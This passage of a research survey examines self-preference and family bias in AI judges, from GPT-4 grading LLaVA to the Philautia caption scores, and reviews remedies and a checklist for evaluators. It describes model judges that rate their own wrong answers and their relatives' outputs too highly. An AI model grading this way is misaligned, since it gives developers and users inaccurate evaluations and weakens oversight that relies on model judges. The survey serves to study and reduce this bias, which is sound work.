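Newer and stronger judges could have an even larger excess, or the trend might not continue. The eight models that Ansari and colleagues tested are far more capable, and all of them favoured their own answers, but the study did not also have each judge rank lists in which another model's equally flawed answer replaced its own. That comparison would show how much of the 1.22 places depends on who wrote the answer.

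## Judges of image descriptions that favour their own models and related ones

GPT-4 had a part in nearly every stage of the LLaVA evaluation. It wrote the 158,000 examples that taught LLaVA to answer questions about pictures, the questions about the COCO photographs and the reference answers, and then it graded both sets of answers. These roles could push LLaVA's relative score in opposite directions:

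| What GPT-4 did | How this could bias the grading | LLaVA's relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the training examples | LLaVA learned to write like GPT-4, and GPT-4 may like that style | Rises |
| Wrote the COCO questions by the same procedure as the training examples | LLaVA had practised on very similar questions | Rises |
| Wrote the reference answers | GPT-4 may overrate its own answers | Falls |
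| Wrote the references from the description it later used for grading | It can check the references against this text, but not the extra details that LLaVA saw in the image | Falls |

Suppose an unbiased judge would give LLaVA 6.5 and the reference 8.5, a relative score of 76.5%. An extra half point for LLaVA raises this to 82.4%, while an extra half point for the reference lowers it to 72.2%. If both get the extra half point, the result is 77.8%, so the relative score can be nearly correct even when the judge inflates both scores.

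Liu and colleagues' scores cannot separate these effects, because GPT-4 had the same roles throughout. LLaVA's improvement on COCO from 21.5% to 85.1% after training cannot separate them either, because the training taught LLaVA to write like GPT-4, its judge, as well as to follow instructions, which is a real improvement.

The comparison with other models is a little more informative, because if GPT-4 overrates its references, every candidate's relative score falls by the same proportion and their order stays the same. A bias towards GPT-4's style would mainly help LLaVA. But to explain all of LLaVA's 29-point lead over BLIP-2, it would have to add about 2.5 points out of 10 to LLaVA's scores, assuming that the references average 8.5. Bias therefore probably explains part of the lead at most.

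One way to measure the bonus would be to train a second copy of LLaVA on another model's examples, then have both teachers judge both copies. A later study did this with text models.

### Models trained on the judge's outputs

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied judges that favour a model because it learned from text written by the judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller "student" models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The students had no prior chat training, so they were unlikely to have already picked up another model's style.

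The teachers then judged pairs of students on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. Let W(s, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher s. For teachers 1 and 2, the excess for the first student is

excess<sub>1</sub> = [W(1, 1) − m<sub>1</sub>] / m<sub>1</sub>, where m<sub>1</sub> = [W(1, 1) + W(1, 2)] / 2

and the preference leakage score is the average of excess<sub>1</sub> and excess<sub>2</sub>. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other's student 40%, both excesses are (60 − 50)/50, so the score is 20%.

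| Teachers, also the judges | Student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral-7B | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen2.5-14B | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral-7B | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen2.5-14B | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Mistral-7B | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.0% | 2.3% |

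Every high score involves Gemini, which weakens Li and colleagues' conclusion that the bias is widespread. If GPT-4o divided the wins equally and Gemini gave its own student 70% of them, the score would be about 21%, even though only Gemini was biased. The low scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could mean that these judges are fair, or that they prefer the same style and so favour each other's students as much as their own.

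The effect weakened as teacher and judge became less closely related. When GPT-4o and Gemini were both the teachers and the judges of Mistral students, the average score was 23.6%. It was still 19.3% to 22.3% when the students learned from an earlier student instead of directly from the judge. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when they were from older series by the same developers.

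Even a small share of the judge's text in the training data raised the score, and larger shares raised it more. The kind of training also mattered. The score was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between answers the student had written. LLaVA's case is closer to the training that gave 23.6%, because LLaVA learned directly from text its judge had written.

The judges did not seem to recognize their own students' answers, since they did about as well as guessing or worse when asked to identify them. But a small classifier trained to identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82.4% of the time, where chance is 33%. The students' answers therefore carried clear traces of their teachers, which the judges may have responded to without being able to name the source.

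To find out which traces mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed stylistic features such as tone and rhythm, to 9.8% when it removed formatting, and only to 11.2% when it changed individual words and phrases. For Llama 3.3 and Gemini, none of the three changes lowered the score by more than about a quarter. Rewriting also adds traces of the rewriting model, so these figures do not fully separate the effects of style, formatting and word choice.

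Public rankings show some evidence of the same bias. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did on another site, and GPT-4 itself one place higher. Four models are too few to show much, but Vicuna is relevant because it is the language model inside LLaVA. Liu and colleagues note that Vicuna was itself trained on machine-written examples, so LLaVA may have resembled its judge even before it was trained on GPT-4's descriptions of pictures.

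### Twelve models that grade one another's captions

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) looked for self-preference in judges that can see the image. Twelve vision-language models wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, giving 54,000 captions. Every model then scored every caption twice, once with the photograph alone and once with the photograph and ten human-written reference captions, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

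Raw averages would be misleading, because some judges are stricter than others and some models write better captions. The researchers therefore standardize the scores in two steps:

1. For each judge, they subtract its average score and divide by the standard deviation of its scores for the 12 writers. This removes differences in strictness and in how widely judges spread their scores.
2. For each writer, they do the same across the 12 judges. This removes differences in the overall quality of the captions.

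A judge's Philautia score, from the Greek word for self-love, is what remains for its own captions after these adjustments. It is positive if, with the adjustments made, the judge rates its own captions more highly than the judges do on average.

Here is a made-up example with three models, A, B and C. Each cell lists the scores from judges A, B and C, in that order, with each model's score for its own captions in bold.

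| Writer | Raw scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.90**, 0.50, 0.75 | **1.22**, 0, 1.22 | **0.71**, −1.41, 0.71 |
| B | 0.80, **0.60**, 0.65 | 0, **1.22**, −1.22 | 0, **1.22**, −1.22 |
| C | 0.70, 0.40, **0.70** | −1.22, −1.22, **0** | −0.71, −0.71, **1.41** |

Judge A's scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the 0.90 it gave its own captions becomes (0.90 − 0.80)/0.082 = 1.22. In step 2, the scores for writer C average −0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.58, so C's score for itself becomes (0 + 0.82)/0.58 = 1.41.

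Model A gives its own captions the highest raw score in the table but has the lowest Philautia score, because judge C scores A's captions just as highly. Model C ranks its own captions only second but has the highest Philautia score, because the other two judges rank them last.

In the real data, all 12 models scored above zero, both with and without reference captions. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, 12 positive scores would occur by chance about once in 4,096 tries. Koyama and colleagues give both scores for 11 of the models:

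| Model | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

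The twelfth, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 1.26 without references.

The scores measure how far a judge stands apart from the others, but not how many points it adds to its own captions. With 12 judges, no standardized score can exceed √11, or about 3.32. InternVL2.5-8B's score is close to this limit, so it was almost alone in rating its captions so highly. But if the other 11 judges agreed almost perfectly, a bonus of one point in 100 could produce such a score.

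One unusual judge can also distort the result for another model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the lowest Philautia score in the table with references, but LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen's captions a standardized score of −3.25, the lowest of all. This increased the standard deviation in step 2, which shrank Qwen's score for itself. When Koyama and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 out, Qwen's Philautia score rose from 0.49 to 0.93. They therefore regard GPT-4o as the better example of a judge with little self-preference.

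GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, also showed only a slight preference for its own answers when Chen and colleagues tested it in 2024. They linked this preference to the rules of conduct it had learned. For example, GPT-4V put great weight on privacy, so it gave high marks to its own cautious answers to questions involving privacy. Gemini scored all the models' answers about equally, but it gave most answers about 4 out of 5, so it may have failed to tell good answers from bad ones rather than judged them fairly.

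### Shared training and shared mistakes

The caption scores also show signs of family preference. Four of the 12 models use language models from the Qwen family: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. Of the 12 standardized scores they gave one another, 9 were positive. Of all possible groups of four models, only one had more positive scores. This evidence is modest, because at least 9 of 12 scores would be positive about 7% of the time if positive and negative scores were equally likely and independent.

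LLaVA-1.5 favoured its two successors, with standardized scores of 1.40 for LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 for LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the layer that connects its visual encoder to its language model. LLaVA-OneVision learned partly from image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model, much as some students in the text experiments learned from earlier students. Nobody has varied these links between the models separately to find out which one matters.

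GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, although they come from different developers. They may have been trained on some of the same text, but neither their training data nor GPT-4o's design is public. A judge from another company may therefore not be independent of the model it grades.

Some judges gave high scores to their own captions even when the captions were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's caption for a photograph of some wood described the wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not there. Most judges gave this caption less than their usual score, but Gemini gave it the maximum of 1.000, compared with its average of 0.761. DeepSeek-VL2 gave 0.940 to its own caption that called a bow a blowgun.

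Koyama and colleagues present these cases as self-preference, but the judge may have made the same visual mistake twice. If Gemini misidentified something as beehives when it wrote the caption, it probably did so again when it graded the caption, and would have given full marks to any model that described beehives. Having Gemini grade another model's caption with the same error would test this. Roytburg and colleagues ran a similar test with equally wrong text answers.

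### A panel of judges

The researchers also combined several models into a panel of judges, Pomms, which uses a weighted combination of their scores. They chose the models and weights to match human ratings of captions, then measured how much the panel favoured particular writers. The least biased version contains GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2, and works without reference captions.

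| Captions by | Model's own score | Panel's score |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.83 | −0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.05 | 0.01 |

The panel agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did alone. Its rank correlation with human ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 56.4 on the Nebula dataset, against 56.1 for GPT-4o, and 59.0 on Flickr8k-Expert, against 61.5. A smaller panel of GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B and Eagle2 did better on both, with 56.6 and 62.7, but had slightly more bias. Either panel takes more computation than a single judge because several models have to grade every caption.

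A panel dilutes a preference that only one member has, but it cannot remove one that most members share. The Philautia score would not reveal a shared preference either, because Step 2 compares each judge with the average of all the judges. A panel's verdict is already close to an average, so it will tend to score near zero even if all its members like the same kind of caption.

### Whether losing the image makes self-preference worse

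A judge that cannot see the image has less evidence about which answer is right, so the wording may influence its verdict more. If the judge also prefers its own wording, removing the image should make it favour its own answers more.

The logistic model that Chen, Wang and colleagues used for the DBG score makes this argument more exact. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with a better one, and the image is the only way to tell which is better. With the image, the gap in quality is δ = −2, and an unbiased judge would choose its own answer σ(−2) = 12% of the time. A bias of b = 0.5 towards its own wording raises this by 6 percentage points, to 18%. Without the image, the judge can't detect the gap, so the same bias raises the rate by 12 points, from 50% to 62%.

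The judge now chooses its own wrong answer 44 points more often than before, but 38 of those points come from not seeing the image, which would increase its choice of another model's wrong answer by the same amount.

Two findings support parts of the argument. Zou and colleagues found that informativeness bias, which also comes from the text of the answers, rose when they removed the image. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of text judges from four open-weight model families, the estimated family preference shrank by 61% after accounting for how predictable the wording was to the judge. The paper warns that this does not establish cause, and its measure of predictability covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

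There is also reason to expect the opposite. A judge that sees the image can wrongly confirm its own answer by repeating the visual mistake that led to it, as Gemini may have done with the beehives. Without the image, it cannot repeat that mistake.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision-language models answer questions about medical images, then had each model judge wrong answers from all six. The judges saw the image but did not know which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

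The judges therefore favoured their own mistakes even when they could see the image. This is probably partly because models repeat their mistakes. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. Models also accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary photographs.

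Jin and colleagues also replaced each image with a very similar one from the same collection. The judges still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. A wrong answer accepted both times may have had little to do with the original image, but the similar image could also have led to the same mistake. The main results do not compare the judge's own answers with other models' after the swap, so they do not show whether the swap affected self-preference.

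No study seems to have tested the argument directly. Chen and colleagues tested judges with and without the image but did not report self-preference separately for each condition. Koyama and colleagues varied only the reference captions. Removing them raised the Philautia score of four models and clearly lowered that of six others, so self-preference did not consistently rise when judges had less evidence. But those scores are relative, and the judges still had the image.

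A direct test would have the same judge grade its own wrong answers and equally wrong answers from other models, with and without the image, and measure how the gap between the two acceptance rates changes. To apply to LLaVA, the test would also need a condition in which the judge reads a written description of the image, because GPT-4 was given one.

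## What reduces self-preference, and at what cost

A judge that always rejected its own answers would never choose one that was worse, but it would also reject every one that was better. Researchers therefore have to test a remedy on both kinds of pair. As before, a is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, and L and U are how often it chooses that answer when it is better and when it is worse. Then

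accuracy = aL + (1 − a)(1 − U)

With the earlier values of a = 0.6, L = 0.9 and U = 0.4, accuracy is 0.54 + 0.24 = 0.78. Suppose a remedy halves U to 0.2 but also lowers L to 0.7. Accuracy is then 0.42 + 0.32 = 0.74, so the judge makes more mistakes than before.

### Disguising the author

If a judge favours answers it recognizes as its own, rewording them should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng tried this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. An outside model, Llama-3.3-70B, then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, and the judge compared the altered answer with another model's.

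| Judge | Right when its own answer was wrong | Recognized its own answer | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% | −0.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% | +2.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% | +2.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% | +0.1% |

The gains are small, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Six of the nine judges tested became more accurate overall. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.8%, for DeepSeek-V3, which also had one of the strongest preferences for its own wrong answers.

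The synonyms do not seem to have reduced self-preference by making the answers worse. The judges reacted much less to the same changes in other models' answers, and people who compared 500 answers with their altered versions found no difference in quality. It is less clear that the synonyms worked by hiding the author. The judges' recognition of their own answers fell by only one to three points, and Mistral-Small, which gained the most, had already rarely recognized its own. The new words may instead have made the text less predictable to the judge.

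Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove all difference in style by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Recognition and self-preference both rose. The answers still defended different options, and the judge apparently chose the one it agreed with. The judge may also have weakened the rival's argument while paraphrasing it, since it had reached a different conclusion.

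In another experiment, the judge wrote a reason for the rival's correct option, and the judge's own wrong option was paired with the rival's reasoning. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when the reason for it was in their own words. This suggests that both an answer's style and the judge's agreement with it matter. Disguising who wrote an answer can weaken the influence of style, but a judge that believes a wrong answer will probably still prefer it, whoever seems to have written it.

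The same approach helped with code. An outside model rewrote two Llama judges' programs in a different style, and the researchers kept only the versions that still gave the same output. When a judge's own program was wrong, one judge became more accurate against at least four of the six rivals and the other against three, and neither became less accurate against any. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy against GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 23% to 55%, although it recognized its own code at least as often as before. The percentages suggest that this comparison had only 22 pairs.

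Some of the errors corrected by disguising a judge's own answers may be unrelated to authorship. Roytburg and colleagues used the same reading questions in a control that substituted equally wrong answers for the judge's own. Llama-4-Scout favored its own wrong answers 6.5 points more than the substitutes, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B favored their own less than the substitutes.

Chen, Wang and colleagues rewrote both answers instead of one. DeepSeek-V3 put them into the same "attractive" or "humorous" style, and the researchers compared the DBG scores, which measure how far a judge's win rate for itself exceeds the referees':

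| Judge | New style | DBG score before | DBG score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The Llama models here had no chat training, while the Qwen models did. To check that rewriting had preserved the content, the researchers compared numerical representations of the answers before and after, and found that they largely overlapped. But such representations mainly capture what a text is about, and could easily miss a changed date or a dropped "not".

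Rewriting takes an extra model call for every answer, and the judge no longer grades what the candidate wrote. If clarity or tone is part of the test, rewriting removes some of what the evaluation is meant to measure. Rewriting is riskier still with a text-only judge. If an answer correctly mentions "luggage" and the rewriting model changes this to "boxes", a judge with only a description of the photograph may mark the detail as invented.

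Chen, Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of conversations. Their DBG scores fell to 2.1 and 1.1, apparently from 10.5 and 2.1 before this training, though the paper labels the earlier figures unclearly. The developers' own chat versions, which were trained differently, scored 6.1 and 7.6. But the shared training may have made the two models write similarly and prefer the same kind of answer. In that case they would judge each other fairly but could still be biased against a third model. Also, few people who run evaluations can retrain the models.

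### Steering the judge's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can shift these numbers to change the model's behaviour without retraining it. In the simplest version, they record the activations when the judge wrongly chooses its own answer and again when it chooses fairly. The difference between the two averages is called a steering vector:

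v = average for fair verdicts − average for self-preferring verdicts

If each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (2, 5) for fair verdicts and (3, 1) for self-preferring ones, v would be (−1, 4). When the judge grades a new pair, a program adds a multiple of v to the judge's activations, which should push the judge towards a fair verdict.

*Breaking the Mirror* (2025), an earlier paper by Roytburg and several of the same colleagues, built such vectors with two methods and compared them with prompt instructions and Direct Preference Optimization, which retrains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Steering with the vectors prevented undeserved self-preference in up to 97% of cases, but it also made the judge's verdicts unstable when its own answer was better.

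Mahbub and Feng say that steering also reverses roughly half of the correct verdicts. They give a range of 0.47% to 0.93%, which fits that description only if they meant 47% to 93%. In the example above, preventing 97% of undeserved choices lowers U from 0.4 to 0.012, and reversing half of the deserved ones lowers L from 0.9 to 0.45, so accuracy falls from 0.78 to about 0.67. At that 97% rate, steering would improve this judge's accuracy only if it reversed fewer than about 29% of the deserved choices.

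A vector that pushed the judge towards the other model's answer in every case would also do very well on undeserved choices, so the 97% does not show that steering removes a specific bias. The vector also depends on the examples used to build it. Roytburg and colleagues warn in their later paper that remedies may target the judge's uncertainty about hard questions instead of a preference for its own work. Steering adds almost no computation to a judgement, but it requires access to the model's activations, which developers of proprietary models do not normally provide.

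### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking the judge to reason before it decides is much easier. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared judges that gave only a verdict, judges that first wrote a short explanation, and models trained to reason at length. The table shows the harmful rate, which is how often a judge chose its own answer when only the other answer was correct, averaged over five judges. The average length of the reasoning is in brackets.

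| Test | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2% | 29.3% (157 tokens) | 21.7% (981 tokens) |
| MMLU | 65.9% | 54.1% (170 tokens) | 48.8% (479 tokens) |
| MBPP+ | 52.2% | 32.0% (281 tokens) | 11.1% (1,348 tokens) |

A judge that gives only a verdict writes a single token, so even short reasoning makes its output much longer. The comparison with long reasoning is rough because it used different models, each judging its own answers. The judges could also declare a tie, which does not count as choosing their own answer. If reasoning led to more ties, the harmful rate would fall even if the judges did not choose the correct answer more often.

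A judge that reasons may also just be better at finding mistakes, whoever made them. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by applying their control to judges that gave short reasoning. The table shows how much more often each judge backed its own wrong answers than the substitutes, in percentage points, without and then with reasoning:

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
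| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

They call the results inconsistent and say that self-preference tended to rise on MMLU. Four of the five judges did back their own wrong answers more often there, but the excess over the substitutes fell for all five. Overall, the excess fell in 11 of the 15 combinations, so their figures are more favorable to reasoning than their summary is. The main exception is mathematics, where the excess rose by 8 to 21 points for three judges.

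These changes are imprecise because the samples with and without reasoning differ greatly in size. On MATH500, the figures for the three Qwen judges come from only 24 to 29 questions each without reasoning, and from 102 to 148 with it. An apparent rise could partly reflect which questions were used.

Other tests give little reason to expect that more reasoning will remove the bias. Pombal and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of proprietary judges did not reduce the bias on IFEval, an instruction-following test. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on the same base and found DBG scores of 2.6 for the ordinary chat model, 4.8 for one reasoning model and 0.6 for another, QwQ-32B. But the referees gave QwQ-32B's answers a win rate of 92.4%, so it had little room to overrate them.

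### Replacing the overall verdict with criteria

A judge that answers a list of yes-or-no questions has less freedom than one that chooses the better answer overall. A question such as "Does the answer contain a comma?" leaves no obvious room for preference. Pombal and colleagues tested whether such criteria remove self-preference, using 541 IFEval prompts whose instructions a program can check.

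They did not remove self-preference completely. Eleven of the 12 judges were more likely to pass their own failed outputs than those of unrelated models, with ratios of up to 1.47, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53.

The bias was much larger for code, where each criterion was whether a program would pass a particular test. GPT-5's ratio was 20.15, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. An accurate judge can have a very high ratio because it wrongly passes so few of other models' failures. If it passed 0.5% of their failures and 10% of its own, the ratio would be 20.

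GPT-5's failures might also be unusually hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the outputs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, but it was zero in the easiest. Difficulty does not seem to explain the whole effect. GPT-5 may also have repeated its own mistakes when it graded the programs.

Criteria still work better than asking which answer is better. In a comparison of open-weight judges on IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they applied criteria. But giving each answer a single score worked about as well as criteria, so the benefit may come from judging answers one at a time instead of side by side. Separate criteria can also help when judges compare two answers directly, as in the five-quality method of Yang, Hu and colleagues.

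Self-preference also depends on the wording and subject of the criteria. On HealthBench's medical conversations, judges overrated their own answers more on criteria that describe a fault, such as giving unsafe advice, than on criteria that describe a desirable quality. The effect was even larger for some subjects, including communication and emergency referrals. After adjustment for its general leniency, Gemma 3 4B's scores for its own answers were nearly 11 points out of 100 too high.

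Removing the criteria on which judges disagreed reduced self-preference on IFEval. On a medical test, doing so could also remove the most important questions, such as whether a worrying symptom needs urgent care. Criteria also take a lot of work to write and apply. HealthBench has 48,562 of them for 5,000 conversations, so a judge that considers them one at a time needs an average of almost ten calls per answer.

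### Unrelated judges and panels

The most obvious remedy is to use a judge that did not write any of the answers. This removes self-preference in the strict sense but not family preference, and undisclosed training data can make it hard to tell which models are related.

An unrelated judge may also be less capable. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. When exactly one of two mathematical answers was correct and the judge had written one of them, Qwen2.5-72B chose correctly 92.4% of the time and Gemma 2 27B 71.4%. Replacing a strong judge with a weaker, unrelated one could therefore add many ordinary mistakes while removing only a small bias.

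Some simple arithmetic shows why a panel of judges can dilute individual preferences but not shared ones. If n judges score the same answer and their random errors cancel out, then

average score = quality + shared bias + (sum of individual biases) / n

Adding judges dilutes one judge's preference for its own answers, but not a bias that all the judges share. Suppose an answer deserves 70 points, and one of three judges wrote it and adds 6 points. The average score is 72, and it would be 71 with six judges. But if every judge adds 6 points for numbered steps, a 70-point answer with numbered steps averages 76 however many judges there are.

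Voting can make a shared bias worse. Suppose each judge independently chooses the worse of two answers 60% of the time because it has the style they all like. A majority of three then chooses the worse answer

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8%

of the time, and a majority of five does so 68.3% of the time. The panel's verdicts become more consistent, and more of them are wrong.

A panel can also favour its own members over models outside it. If each of three judges adds 6 points to its own answers, each judge's model gains 2 points in the panel's average score. The order among the three stays the same, but each has an advantage over models outside the panel.

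Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges from different model families on IFEval. The panel was at least as accurate as its members. Like the Pomms panel for captions, it reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families.

*Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Genii, a training method that polls a group of judge models and uses the results to train each one, without human labels. The trained judges outperformed models trained on labelled judgements, and they improved even when the models being polled were weaker.

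Once trained, such a judge can work alone, so the user doesn't have to run a whole panel for every verdict. But the training takes computation and requires models that the user can modify. If the whole panel favors the same misleading style, training on its verdicts could also reinforce that preference, and without human labels the researchers might not notice.

### Checking whether the ranking depends on the judge

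An evaluation with a biased judge can still rank models correctly if the differences between the models are large enough. A benchmark with several judges makes this easy to check. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to grade how seven models respond to 500 prompts involving risks to children. The judges score each response from 1 to 5, and a threshold turns the result into "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The judges' prompt includes graded examples, and the researchers calibrated the judges with ratings by parents and clinicians.

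GPT-5.4 is on the panel and also wrote some of the responses, so it grades its own work. To check whether this affects the results, one can recalculate the ranking without the judge related to a candidate. In this made-up example, model X comes from the same developer as judge 1, and the numbers are the percentages of responses that each judge found unacceptable.

| Model | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average of all three | Without judge 1 |
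|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Y | 13 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Z | 40 | 38 | 42 | 40 | 40 |

X beats Y only when the panel includes a model from X's developer, so the evaluation does not show which is safer. Z is last in every column. Failure rates in CAREBench ranged from 2% to 58%, and a bias of a few points could easily swap two neighbouring models but could not swap the best and worst.

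If removing a judge changes the ranking, that does not prove the judge was biased, because it may have been the only one to detect a real difference. The ranking can also stay the same when all the judges share a bias. Human ratings can help with both problems, but human raters also disagree. When a second parent re-rated 30 of the CAREBench prompts, the two ratings agreed 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.525. When parents compared two responses, they chose opposite winners in 17.5% of cases. A small lead may therefore be smaller than the disagreement among raters.

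### An order of checks

Someone running an evaluation can start with the cheapest checks and stop when the remaining uncertainty no longer affects the decision:

1. List who wrote what. This includes the answers, the questions, the reference answers, any image descriptions and, as far as anyone knows, the training data. If the judge or a related model appears in the list, look for an equally capable judge that does not.
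2. Test the judge on answers with known verdicts. Compare its accuracy with random guessing, and show it each pair in both orders. Correcting self-preference will not make a judge reliable if it cannot tell good answers from bad ones.
3. If the judge works only from text, grade a sample with the description, without it and, if possible, with the image. Have someone who can see the images look at the details that the judge called invented. If a model wrote the descriptions, check also whether related candidates do better with them than with descriptions by a person, since they may repeat the same visual mistakes.
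4. Rank the models again with an unrelated judge, or with each member of the panel left out in turn. If the order holds, small biases probably do not matter for the ranking. If two models change places, treat them as tied until there is better evidence.
5. If a close result matters, run the equally wrong control. For a text-only judge, use the same descriptions for the judge's own answers and the substitutes. Detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 40% and 35% in four out of five attempts takes roughly 1,500 cases of each kind, or fewer if both kinds come from the same questions.
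6. Try a remedy only after these checks, starting with short reasoning or separate criteria, which need no access to the model's internals. Test it on new pairs, including ones in which the judge's own answer is better.
7. Pay people to grade the cases that still decide the result. For answers about images, they need to see the images.
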